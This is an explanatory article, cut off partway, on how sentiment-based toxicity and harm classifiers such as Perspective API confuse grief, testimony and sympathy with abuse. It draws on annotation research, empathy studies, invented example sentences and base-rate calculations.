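# How sentiment-based harm classifiers treat text about victims and suffering

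## What "negative" means in sentiment and harm labels

Harm classifiers are models that score text as toxic, abusive or otherwise harmful. Websites use them to hold back comments, and companies that build language models use them to choose training text and check their models' output. Sentiment classifiers are more general and score how positive or negative a text is. Text can be very negative without being harmful, as a mother's account of her sons' deaths usually is. A harm classifier is sentiment-based if negative feeling is its label or largely determines its score. Such a classifier can penalise testimony, mourning and tragic fiction along with abuse.

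Sentiment and harm classifiers usually learn from thousands of texts that annotators have labeled. Training finds the features of wording that go with each label, and the model uses them to predict labels for new text. Its predictions therefore depend heavily on the question the annotators answered, and if that question combined several judgments, the predictions will combine them too.

### Sentiment labels

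Sentiment analysis is an umbrella term, according to Mohammad's survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020). Most often it means finding the valence of a text, which a system reports as positive, negative or neutral, as a star rating, or as a number between 0 and 1. The field took shape around the turn of the century with programs that judged customer reviews. Later systems work on whole documents, single sentences, or one aspect of a thing. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), another survey, gives the example of a reviewer who likes a camera but dislikes its battery. It describes the goal of sentiment analysis as finding "the attitude or emotional tone" of a writer, although attitude and emotional tone can differ.

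A single "negative" label works well for product reviews because the different things it can mean usually occur together. When a customer writes that a new kettle leaked all over the counter, something bad has happened, the customer is annoyed, the customer thinks poorly of the kettle, and other shoppers will hesitate to buy one. In writing about wars, funerals or families, some of these four things are often present without the others.

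A system can produce a score without separating the meanings of "negative". The simplest method uses a lexicon, which lists words with their valences. In Mohammad's sample entries, "delighted" is positive, "death" and "shout" are negative, and "furniture" is neutral. A program that adds up these valences will rate an obituary as negative whatever its writer thought of the dead person. Newer models weigh words in context, which helps with phrases like "not good", but they cannot determine from context which meaning of "negative" their annotators had in mind.

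### Four meanings of "negative"

Event valence is how good or bad the things described are for those they happen to. Mohammad gives the example of a speaker, Sarah, who says that "the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis". The event is clearly bad, but Sarah may be heartbroken or may simply be reading the news as part of her job. Mohammad argues that developers must decide in advance whether to label such a speaker negative or neutral, and more generally whether the label describes the speaker, the listener or someone mentioned in the text. The sentence alone does not settle this. Some developers choose neutral. For example, the prompts in *LLMs for Targeted Sentiment in News Headlines* (2024) instruct a language model to label a Croatian headline neutral when its author only means to inform. Other developers label the text negative because the event is bad. Both choices are defensible,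 but they produce scores that mean different things despite having the same name.

The writer's own emotion is a separate question. Mohammad (2016), in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, proposed a questionnaire in which annotators label it directly. For "Mugabe killed millions during his rule", the right answer is that the writer's emotional state is unknown, because the sentence gives no clue to it. For "Arggh! When will politicians learn to govern?" the answer is negative. A writer's emotion can also be the opposite of their opinion. For example, a politician who tweets about a rival's old indiscretion may think badly of the rival but be delighted by the news.

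Author attitude is what the writer feels or wants toward a particular person or group, the target. The guide's example is "Sorry to see Mugabe kill so many civilians", where the attitude toward Mugabe is negative. The sentence also mentions the civilians but expresses no hostility toward them. Researchers also use the term stance for a writer's position for or against a target. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) note in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* that a document can contain negative sentiment while its stance is positive. For example, a charity's appeal for refugees may be bleak throughout while fully supporting them.

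Sentiment systems can mistake bad news for a negative opinion of the people in it. The programs in *Sentiment Analysis in the News* (Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues, 2013), which tracked opinion about public figures, tended to give people negative scores for appearing in bad news, such as the 2008 financial crisis, even when they were trying to help. Human annotators also had trouble. Their agreement on newspaper quotations began below 50% and rose to as much as 60% once the instructions told them to label only the sentiment toward the target and ignore whether the news was good or bad. Further rules, including a ban on using background knowledge, raised agreement to 81% across 1,592 quotations. Of the 1,292 quotations on which annotators agreed, 865 expressed no opinion of the target.

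Those figures suggest that much of the early disagreement came from the question annotators were asked, not from carelessness. They also make the method look slightly better than it is, because Balahur and colleagues got their high agreement partly by excluding whatever a reader has to infer, and much of the attitude in news has to be inferred. According to *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* (2021), a key way articles convey an attitude toward people is by describing what those people did. A report of someone's bad conduct may therefore be a neutral record or an implied condemnation, and the words alone may not show which.

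The last of the four meanings is the text's effect on readers. Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EmoBank*, give the example of the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". The journalist may feel nothing, while Italian and French readers have strong and opposite feelings. To study the difference between writers and readers, they collected two sets of ratings for about 10,000 English sentences from news, fiction, letters, blogs and other genres. One group of annotators judged the emotion the writer expressed, and another judged the emotion an average reader would feel. The reader ratings were further from neutral, and the difference was statistically significant. A label based on readers' emotions will therefore tend to make a text look more emotional than a label based on the writer's. The "average reader" is a simplification, though, because averaging the joy of Italian readers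 with the misery of French readers would give a rating that matches neither group.

Many annotation projects have not asked these questions separately, but only whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral, leaving the annotator to work out the rest. This approach is cheap and needs little training, which is why Mohammad's 2016 guide also contains a short questionnaire that deliberately puts the speaker's emotion, the speaker's opinion and the description of good or bad events into one category. The longer version asks about the speaker's emotion, the main target, the attitude toward that target and how most people regard it. Mohammad concedes that crowd workers may struggle to tell some of those questions apart.

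### Toxicity and Perspective API

Toxicity is a different label, and its best-known definition concerns manners and the effect on readers more than feelings. The definition comes from Perspective API, a web service run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The service scores short texts sent by other programs for toxicity and for related attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive someone out of the conversation. The definition mentions neither negative emotion nor a target.

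The annotators' instructions were looser than the public definition. Rieder and Skop (2021) reproduce them in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, a study of how Jigsaw built the service. The instructions covered rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments and also any comment "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the public definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, while the instructions accepted either one alone. The difference could matter a good deal for text about suffering. A courteous but harrowing account of a death falls outside the public definition, but some readers would still leave the discussion, so an annotator who took the instructions literally could mark the account toxic. How often annotators did so is hard to establish from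 outside, because Jigsaw published little about who they were or how they worked.

At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. The model trained on those labels gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. Rieder and Skop explain that the score represents how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as toxic, so a comment that scores 0.9 is not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.6. Researchers often converted the score to a yes-or-no label using a threshold such as 0.7, and many did not report the threshold.

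Hartmann and colleagues also doubt the premise that toxicity drives people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. They conclude that the definition treats something that depends on the reader as a property of the text. This objection is fair, and the World Cup example raises the same problem.

The service spread despite this. The project grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign, and its first aim was to stop abuse from silencing people. Google's *When computers learn to swear* announced the launch in 2017 and described a trial at *The New York Times*, where moderators reviewed about 11,000 comments a day and could open comments on only about a tenth of articles. Perspective was free and fast, came to cover 18 languages, and handled 500 million requests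 a day at its peak.

Researchers adopted Perspective as the standard measure of toxicity. In the review by Hartmann and colleagues, 83 papers used it as a baseline against other detectors, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Hartmann and colleagues attribute much of this use to convenience, Google's reputation and the wish for comparable results, and argue that nobody had shown the tool to be valid for these purposes. The results were also not reliably comparable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

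Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites changes in AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool as reasons for the closure, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text so that others can keep studying it. Perspective's concept of toxicity will remain in use because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Detoxify's documentation warns that the model scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

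### Where harm classifiers are used

Online platforms were the original customers. Each site decides how to use a score. Rieder and Skop describe how Disqus, a commenting service, shows it to human moderators as a tag, and how the newspaper *El País* warns commenters before they post. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation, but many large platforms nonetheless now depend on automation. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) recall how rapidly platforms were adopting it one month into the COVID-19 pandemic.

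Developers of language models use the same kind of score to filter text before training, dropping what a classifier flags. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to reduce harmful training data and to evaluate what their models wrote. Mistakes at this stage are harder to notice than mistakes in moderation, because nobody complains when a filter removes a page from a training set. A user whose comment disappears may complain, and a moderator can restore it.

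A harm score can also act as a reward signal in post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. A reward model scores the assistant's answers, and training adjusts the assistant so that its later answers score higher. If the reward model gives low scores to sad material as well as cruel material, the assistant will learn to avoid both.

Guard models are harm classifiers, usually language models themselves, that check what users send to a deployed AI system and what the system sends back. Operators of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights anyone can download, supply a written policy defining harm when running the model.

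None of these uses requires a sentiment label, and Perspective's annotators did not have to say whether a comment was sad. A classifier can still become sentiment-based if it learns to treat negative emotion as sufficient for the harmful label, an error called false sufficiency.

### Five sentences

Five invented sentences make the difficulty concrete. They concern a mother whose two sons die when soldiers burn her village.

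- **A.** "The soldiers burned the village and her two sons died in the fire."
- **B.** "Nobody should have to bury two sons. I can't stop thinking about her."
- **C.** "The men who did this are cowards and belong in prison."
- **D.** "She drank through the funeral and lied to her daughter about it."
- **E.** "Women like her deserve to lose their children."

An annotator who must give each sentence a single polarity, and who counts bad events, distress and criticism as negative, will mark all five sentences negative. A describes a catastrophe, B expresses distress, C condemns the killers, D reports bad conduct and E wishes a loss on people. Only E is hostile to a person for being flawed. A label could show this difference if it recorded the author's attitude toward each target separately, an approach called directed regard. A developer who used the single polarity to screen out E would also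 remove the other four.

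## How empathy for a victim differs from hostility toward a flawed character

Most people can immediately tell that the writer of B is sad for the mother and the writer of E is hostile to her. It is harder to turn that difference into an annotation rule, because "empathy" covers several states and sympathy for one person often comes with anger at someone else.

### Concern and distress

Psychologists separate two reactions to another person's suffering. Empathic concern is a warm, compassionate feeling for the person who suffers, while personal distress is the observer's own upset at witnessing it. *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors* (Fabi, Weber and Leuthold, 2019) describes the behaviour theorists expect from each. Concern should make people want to help, and distress should make them want to relieve their own upset, which they can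 do by walking away.

In one experiment, 58 students looked at pictures of people who were grieving, had severe chest pain or were in no pain. Grief produced more concern, and physical pain produced more distress. The students' general level of empathy made no significant difference. The experiment did not test reading, but if text has a similar effect, the same annotator could react differently to an account of people injured in a fire and an account of a funeral.

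Language researchers have often used "empathy" without saying which reaction they mean. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, sorted 48 papers by how they defined empathy, and 28 had no definition or only a vague one. Many treated it as recognising an emotion and replying in a matching tone. That leaves out cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else thinks and feels. A person can do this without feeling any warmth toward them.

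### What readers of sad news reported

*Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories* (Buechel, Buffone and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used dataset that scores concern and distress separately. Two psychology students picked 418 news articles that were likely to move readers, and 403 participants each read five of them. After each article, participants rated their own feelings from 1 to 7 on fourteen words, then wrote a message about the article as if to friends. The concern score, which the paper calls empathy, is the average rating for six of the words (warm, tender, sympathetic, softhearted, moved, compassionate). The distress score is the average for the other eight (worried, upset, troubled, perturbed, grieved, disturbed, alarmed, distressed). The researchers discarded participants who had ignored the instructions, which left 1,860 messages.

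Empathy and distress scores had a correlation of 0.451. People who felt more of one tended to feel more of the other, but either score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Both scales were internally consistent, so noisy ratings explain little of the remaining variation. A reader can be upset without feeling much tenderness, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a participant who wrote about the murder of two women overseas scored 5.5 for distress and 4.0 for empathy, while one who wrote about a couple's separation scored 3.1 for distress and 4.8 for empathy.

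All eight distress words are unpleasant, but most of the six empathy words are not, so a sentiment score will probably follow a writer's distress more closely than their concern. Distress is not a sign of selfishness here, despite what the theory predicts, because "grieved" is one of the distress words and the writer of B would raise their distress score by mourning.

A low distress score doesn't indicate goodwill either. Another participant, who scored 1.3 for distress and 1.0 for empathy, mocked a man who had smashed Donald Trump's star on the Hollywood Walk of Fame, calling him a "dingus" with a pathetic life. A filter that treated distress as a warning sign would rank this message as the safest of the three, although it is the only one that insults anybody.

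Buechel and colleagues asked the writers for ratings because outsiders can only guess what a writer felt. But some of these ratings are hard to believe. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked at a later version of the data. One participant wrote "my heart just breaks" about families in a war but rated their own empathy at 1.0, the lowest possible score. Two language models scored the essay 6.4 and 6.08. A flat summary of a mining disaster was rated 7.0 by its writer and below 2 by both models.

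Hasan and colleagues attribute such cases to careless participants. They replaced the ratings that differed most from a language model's and trained a smaller model on the revised data. Its median correlation with unaltered ratings rose from 0.331 to 0.453, which suggests that many of the replaced ratings were mistakes. Some may have been honest, since people can write kind words and feel nothing. Psychologists would want to know about that mismatch, but moderators have only the text, so the attitude it expresses is more useful for a harm label than the feeling behind it.

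Outsiders' judgments also have a weakness, because they agree only weakly with reports from the people who received the support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports median agreement of 0.33 for crowd workers and only 0.11 for trained experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Anger on a victim's behalf

Researchers choosing tasks for a language benchmark had crowd workers guess news readers' distress and empathy ratings from the readers' messages alone. In one solved example from the instructions, the writer says "I really hate ISIS" and wants the terrorist group destroyed before it hurts anyone else. The example gives ratings of 7 for distress and 1 for empathy, even though the writer also pities the "poor people" whom the group kills and imprisons.

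This rating makes sense because the scale's questions are about warmth and tenderness, and a furious person may feel neither. Anger is on neither list of words, so it can only be recorded as being upset or disturbed. Someone angry because people are dying can get the same empathy score as someone sneering at a vandal, so a score of 1 does not mean that the writer is indifferent to the victims.

Sentence C raises the same difficulty. "The men who did this are cowards and belong in prison" is hostile because of what happened to the mother and her sons. In *What is Sympathy?*, Malbois (2022) distinguishes the object of an emotion, which is what the emotion is about, from its focus, which is the person or thing someone cares about that explains why they feel it. In Malbois's example, a man fears that his ex-partner will get hurt, but only because he needs a babysitter that weekend. The object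 of his fear is the ex-partner's accident, and its focus is his own plans. In C, the object of the anger is the soldiers and their crime, and the natural reading is that its focus is the family.

On this account, sympathy includes any emotion that has another person as its focus, so anger can be a form of sympathy. Malbois thinks contempt cannot be, because nobody feels contempt for someone else's sake. C seems to contain both anger and contempt. The demand for prison fits anger on the family's behalf, while "cowards" expresses contempt. One could reply that the contempt also comes from caring about the family, but the word expresses only what the writer thinks of the soldiers.

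It is uncertain whether people who feel for a victim become more aggressive toward others. *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* (2014) describes an experiment in which 162 participants could assign hot sauce to a stranger's competitor, who had provoked nobody. Participants with certain gene variants assigned more when they were induced to feel empathy for the stranger, in one case only if the stranger was also distressed. The sample is small for a study of gene interactions, so the result may not replicate.

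Other findings suggest that aggression is more likely to accompany personal distress than empathic concern. In an experiment from *The Impact of Emotions and Empathy-Related Traits on Punishment Behavior*, people prone to personal distress sent more insulting feedback to other players, including one who had treated them fairly. Empathic concern was unrelated to those choices. *Helping or punishing strangers* cites a study of people who witnessed an unfair division of money. Those high in empathic concern preferred to help the victim, while those low in it preferred to punish the offender. These are tendencies across people, however, so a moderator cannot use them to determine why a particular stranger wrote C.

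### Empathy and toxicity in the same text

Toxic language drives people out of conversations, and empathetic language tends to keep them there. In *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) proposed that the two might be opposites and tried to use this to make a language model less toxic.

Lahnala and colleagues used a method that steers a model while it writes. The model gives every possible next word a score, *z*. An "expert" model trained on acceptable text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text also score each word, giving *z*⁺ and *z*⁻. The system chooses the next word using *z* + 2(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻), which favours words more typical of acceptable text than of toxic text. In the original version, the expert was trained on 2.3 million lines from online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. Lahnala and colleagues used only 7,500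 to 30,000 of these lines, those a classifier scored as most likely to be empathetic.

The classifier followed EPITOME, a scheme for describing replies to people seeking support. A reply can express a feeling such as warmth or concern (an emotional reaction), show that the writer understands the other person (an interpretation), or ask about the person's feelings or experiences (an exploration). The team tested each kind of training text on 10,000 prompts, generating 25 continuations per prompt, and measured how often at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity on Perspective.

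| Expert's training text | Lines | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Explorations | 7,500 | 9.9% |
| All non-toxic comments | 2.3 million | 13.3% |
| Interpretations | 7,500 | 14.9% |
| Random non-toxic comments | 7,500 | 16.8% |
| Emotional reactions | 7,500 | 17.3% |

Asking about someone's feelings helped a great deal, but expressing warmth did not help. Lahnala and colleagues had expected warmth to do worse because someone who watches a conflict and feels for one party may turn against the other, as the writer of C does.

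The experiment provides only limited evidence that empathy and toxicity are opposites. All the training text was already non-toxic, so the results cannot show whether empathetic text is usually free of toxicity. Explorations are also mostly questions, so a model trained on them may simply turn a nasty prompt into a question, as happens in one of the printed examples. The paper acknowledges that empathy and toxicity will probably not always be opposites.

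*The uncivil empathy* (Chen, Lau and Frermann, 2023) tested the assumption directly by running 3,081 replies from 55 Reddit mental health forums through Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. Human annotators had already labeled the replies using EPITOME. At least one service flagged 423 of the 2,381 empathetic replies (17.77%) and 109 of the 700 replies without empathy (15.6%, calculated from the paper's counts). Whether a reply was empathetic therefore barely predicted whether it would be flagged. The correlations between individual labels were weak, and some were positive.

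Chen and colleagues checked 50 flagged replies by hand and disagreed with 12 of the flags. Ten of those came from OpenAI's self-harm categories, often because writers had described their own suicidal thoughts before arguing against suicide. EPITOME makes this kind of flag more likely because it counts describing a similar experience as a strong sign of understanding. If the same 24% error rate applies to the empathetic replies, the share that was actually toxic or harmful falls to roughly 13.5%.

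Some of the remaining flags were not about hostility. One of the researchers read 50 flagged, highly empathetic replies and judged 74% of them toxic and 26% helpful. Some writers answered a desperate post by saying they wanted to disappear too, which might do harm without any ill will. Another replied to someone who had panic attacks in the street with an apology and an obscenity aimed at anyone who judged them for it. Like sentence C, that reply is kind to one person and rude about others.

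Chen and colleagues make a good case against treating empathy and toxicity as opposites. EPITOME's annotators judged how a reply treated the person seeking help, while the moderation services scored everything in the reply, whoever it was about. A writer can be warm toward one person and vicious toward another in the same sentence, so there is little reason to expect one measure to fall when the other rises.

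### Authors, narrators and characters

The writer of a forum reply normally speaks for themselves, but a story's author, narrator and characters can have quite different attitudes toward the same person. Robert Browning's poem "My Last Duchess" (1842) is narrated by a duke who shows a visitor the portrait of his late wife, complains that she smiled at everyone, and hints that he had her killed. The duke looks down on her throughout, but few readers have concluded that Browning did.

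Suppose a novelist writes about the burned village. At the funeral, a neighbour looks at the mother and says sentence E aloud. This makes the neighbour cruel, but we can't yet infer anything about the novelist, who is mentioning the words rather than using them and may have written the scene to appall readers. Later the narrator reports sentence D, that the mother drank and lied. The narrator may be criticising her or just describing what happened.

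An author's contempt for a flawed character would have to show in how the book as a whole portrays her, for example by presenting her grief as a joke and her losses as satisfying. A book can do this with a polite narrator and no cruel characters, while one full of cruelty can be entirely sympathetic to her. Counting the cruel acts a book depicts therefore doesn't measure whether the author endorses them.

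Annotators often see too little of a text to judge the author's attitude. D would be part of a tender scene if the next sentence were "Her daughter knew, and put a blanket over her," but it would be an accusation if the next sentence were "That was the sort of mother those boys had." An annotator who sees only D should record the author's attitude as unknown. Even reading the full book does not always settle the question, since critics argue for decades about whether a novelist despised a character.

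### Describing a fault and wishing harm

D and E both mention something bad about the mother, but they use it differently. D describes her conduct. If it is true, her best friend could say it, and so could her daughter in a memoir. A critic might go further and say, "It was cruel to lie to her daughter." This condemns an act, but the critic could still sympathize with the mother and help her while she grieves.

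E says that the mother deserves to lose her children and extends this to "women like her", so it is hostile both to her and to a kind of person. It doesn't condemn any particular act, and it contains no swear words or slurs. Without the generalisation, "She deserved to lose them" would be just as hostile to the mother, but a rule that covered only attacks on groups would miss it.

The writer of C also says that people deserve something bad, so "deserve" cannot be the whole difference. Prison is a lawful response to the soldiers' burning of a village, but the death of her children is not a punishment for the mother's drinking at a funeral, or for anything else. Some sentences are harder to place, such as "Those soldiers should burn the way the boys did," which expresses anger for the victims and also wishes a terrible death on someone. Knowing who the writer feels for is not enough to decide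 whether a website should publish that sentence. Someone has to choose a rule about violent wishes, and it could reasonably cover wishes against soldiers as well as mothers.

Victims with faults pose a further problem for classifiers, because a reader can blame and sympathize with the same person. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were in and commenters judge whether they were to blame. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole*, studied 126,716 of these comments. They recorded the verdict separately from any warmth or understanding toward the poster. Comments that blamed the poster showed less of both overall, but some still showed understanding. In one example, a commenter rules against a woman in a quarrel with her fiancé but agrees that she need not change her name.

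Two annotators tested the empathy questions on 40 comments and agreed only moderately. They disagreed mainly over comments that showed empathy for someone else in the story. Hou and colleagues then clarified the instructions for the language model that labeled the rest. They also found that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a poster who shared their gender. The effect is small, and the stories are mostly about quarrels among family and partners, but it suggests that the choice of annotators could affect how harshly they label the mother in D.

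People can feel concern even for those who have done serious wrong. In an experiment from *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims’ evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, victims rated full punishment as less appropriate when they felt concern for the person who had wronged them (3.94 on average, versus 5.79). *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* gives the example of an embezzler who stole to pay for a nephew's emergency surgery. People who favour harsh penalties in principle still reduce them when they hear such a motive. All these people can sympathise with the offender and still believe the offender did wrong, so a label that forces a choice between sympathy and criticism would misdescribe them.

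Victim-blaming uses a victim's fault to explain or excuse the harm done to them. E is an extreme case, and its logic is poor because the mother drank after her sons had died. Milder cases are harder to recognise. "If she had been home, the boys would have got out" contains no insult and may be true. A hostile stranger might say it to take the blame off the soldiers, but the mother might also say it about herself for years. An annotator needs to know who is speaking and whether they are excusing the killers, which can't be determined from the sentence alone.

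### Why one score cannot separate the sentences

A filter that uses only a polarity score cannot detect any of these differences. If texts B and E have the same score, the filter must keep both or remove both, however complicated its rule is, because it receives the same input for each.

If all five sentences are labeled only "negative", a rule based on that label must keep or remove all of them. Removing a random half of negative texts would not help, because B would be as likely to be removed as E.

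A finer score helps only if hostile and harmless texts happen to get different numbers. B mentions burial and a thought that will not go away, so it might well score as more negative than E. Any cutoff low enough to remove E would then remove B as well. More generally, the best a rule can do at each score is to go with the majority of texts that have it. If 100 texts share a score and 20 of them are hostile, every fixed rule makes at least 20 mistakes among those 100. Adding this up over all scores gives the lowest possible error rate:

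minimum error = Σₛ min[P(*s*, hostile), P(*s*, harmless)]

Here P(*s*, hostile) is the share of all texts that have score *s* and are hostile, and P(*s*, harmless) is the share that have score *s* and are harmless. The minimum error is zero only if no score occurs in both groups. Collecting more texts improves the estimate of this minimum but does not lower it. The same applies to any other single number, including the empathy rating of 1 that the angry message about ISIS shares with the insult to the vandal.

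A classifier that takes the words themselves as input can in principle avoid this limit, because B and E use very different words. But if its developer trains it on "negative" labels as though they meant "harmful", a classifier that learns the task perfectly will label both sentences harmful.

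## How classifiers learn to treat negative emotion as abuse

A model may give a high toxicity score to comment B, which expresses a reader's sorrow for the mother, even if the annotators who labeled its training data judged only whether each comment was toxic and labeled every one correctly. Whether it does depends largely on which comments the developer collected.

### From sampled comments to a shortcut

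Developers usually collect comments from places where people argue. Jigsaw released two collections that developers used to train many later classifiers. One has about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's article discussion pages, and the other has more than 1.8 million from news sites. People seldom go to either place to mourn, but they do insult each other there.

Training favours any feature that helps a model match the annotators' labels, whether or not that feature is what makes a comment toxic. Negative emotion words are a useful feature because people who insult others often call them disgusting or pathetic. In an invented example, annotators mark 100 of 1,000 news site comments as toxic. Negative emotion words appear in 80 of the toxic comments and in 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 125 comments with such words, 80 (64%) are therefore toxic.

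A model that flagged every comment containing one of these words would classify 935 of the 1,000 comments correctly, compared with 900 for a model that flagged nothing. A model can therefore improve its accuracy easily by learning the words, but further improvements are harder to find. If five of the 45 harmless exceptions are about grief, learning to recognise grief would correct only five answers in 1,000.

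Real classifiers use much more than a word list, but they can make similar mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a model tested on 4,000 of the news-site comments. The model flagged 314 comments, of which annotators had marked 196 (62%) as toxic. The harmless comments it flagged tended to be political or emotionally expressive.

### The same cue in a grief forum

Now suppose a forum for bereaved people adopts the invented classifier. Of every 1,000 posts there, 20 are toxic, and 16 of those contain negative emotion words. The same words appear in 588 of the 980 harmless posts, because people are writing about loss. Only 16 of the 604 posts containing these words, or 2.6%, are toxic.

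Bayes' theorem shows where the drop comes from:

share of flags that are right = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the share of posts that are toxic, *r* is the share of toxic posts that contain the words, and *f*, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless posts that contain them. On both sites *r* is 80%. Moving to the forum lowers *p* from 10% to 2% and raises *f* from 5% to 60%. If only *p* had changed, 25% of the flags would be right, compared with 13% if only *f* had changed. The mourners' vocabulary therefore lowers the share of correct flags more than the rarity of abuse does.

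The forum's moderators would discover this when they had to read 604 posts to find 16 toxic ones. The developer would miss it by testing the classifier only on more comments from the news site, where 64% of its flags would still be right.

When harmful messages are rare, even a classifier with few false positives can be wrong about most of the messages it flags. In a commissioned test, Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) evaluated Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for scams, gambling harm and bullying. The service flagged between 0% and 4.3% of harmless English messages, depending on the category. If 1% of real messages were harmful, between 8.3% and 20% of its flags would be correct, by Tuzhykov's deliberately cautious estimates.

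In the same test, Tuteliq flagged none of 126 messages in which victims described incidents that were already over, so a classifier can leave at least some accounts of harm unflagged. However, language models wrote all the test messages, and bereavement was not one of the subjects, so the result may not apply to a grief forum.

### Labels that count negative feeling as harm

On the invented news site, the annotators' labels were right, but the model learned a bad shortcut from them. The problem is different when the developer defines harm to include negative feeling, because adding posts by grieving people to the training data would then only make the classifier flag them more reliably.

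*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) uses such a definition for a filter that users can adjust. It divides harmful text into toxicity, spam and negative sentiment. Its detailed instructions to a language model list messages "expressing sadness, anger, or frustration that may affect others negatively" as harmful. Its examples of negative sentiment come from film reviews, so a sentence complaining about a dull film counts as harmful.

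They defend the definition by arguing that anger and despair can affect readers' well-being, and that people should be able to choose what they see. Someone who has just lost a child might well want a week without sad posts. A personal filter can hide B from that reader and leave it up for everyone else. The definition is harder to defend if a website uses it to delete posts, because one reader's preference then decides what everyone can read.

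When negative sentiment counts as harm, it can also make up most of the "harmful" text. Zhang and colleagues had 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon labeled by hand. Of the 1,202 harmful posts, 755 were labeled negative, 259 toxic and 188 spam. When annotators could choose several labels, they marked 249 posts as both benign and negative. They marked one post as both benign and toxic; it reported the deaths of at least 11 displaced Palestinians and used hashtags such as "Barbarism".

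The broad definition also made classification less accurate. On public datasets, models that checked for all three kinds of harm at once flagged more benign texts than models that checked for one. When the models also had to name the kind of harm, they labeled more than half of the misclassified benign texts "negative". Adding a reason to each example in the instructions cut the false positive rate on Mastodon posts from 22.4% to 1.9%. But this rate counts only mistakes on posts that annotators had labeled benign, so a sad post they had labeled harmful could not count as a false positive, even if its writer meant no harm.

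Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Redefining Toxicity*, define toxic speech by its effect on readers. For them, it is speech that causes stress by going against the accepted morals and norms of communication in its setting. They estimate this with a measure called PONOS, the proportion of negative replies:

PONOS(*x*) = number of negative replies to *x* / number of all replies to *x*

A post with ten replies, six of them negative, scores 0.6. Berezin and colleagues treat 0.5 or more as toxic.

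The best argument for this approach is that communities have different customs. Berezin and colleagues studied a large Reddit forum where many people write in African American Vernacular English. Perspective and similar tools flagged affectionate jokes on the forum that had received no negative replies. The replies show what the forum's members find acceptable, which a classifier cannot learn from the words alone.

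Berezin and colleagues say that bad news can cause stress without being toxic, because it need not break any norm. But their formula has no term for norms, so the result depends on which replies count as negative. Their instructions for classifying replies partly address this by counting shared anger as positive, so the reply "Those soldiers are monsters" should not make the original comment look toxic. The instructions do not mention shared sorrow, so "This is unbearable" could be classified as positive or negative. The human annotators could mark whether a reply condemned the comment or its subject, but the formula does not use that distinction.

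A hostile audience is a more serious problem. If someone posted B in a forum that supported the soldiers, jeering replies could give it a high score, while E could score zero among people who agreed with it. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that PONOS measures a community's disapproval rather than moral truth, and that organised groups could manipulate it. They recommend using it to advise moderators, not to remove posts automatically.

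Their best model predicted which posts count as toxic under PONOS much better than Perspective did. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed posts and false flags, was 0.69, compared with 0.33 for Perspective. This is a weak argument against Perspective, because Jigsaw did not build it to predict negative replies.

Other datasets contain similar labeling choices that are easier to overlook. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a moderation benchmark in which first-person accounts of accidents, sports injuries and past self-harm are labeled "unsafe". A model that labels them safe scores lower, although its answer is defensible. Tuzhykov's test also labels a victim's message harmful if the abuse is ongoing. There the label means that a moderator should see the message, which is sensible, but a website that automatically deleted everything labeled harmful would delete calls for help.

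### How to measure false sufficiency

Soon after Perspective launched, critics suspected it of confusing negativity with abuse. In a 2017 ConceptNet blog post, *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, Speer wrote that the service equated toxicity with "saying anything with negative sentiment". Perspective gave "Google, you made a very bad investment" a score of 61% and "Let's go get Mexican food" 29%, compared with 9% for Italian food.

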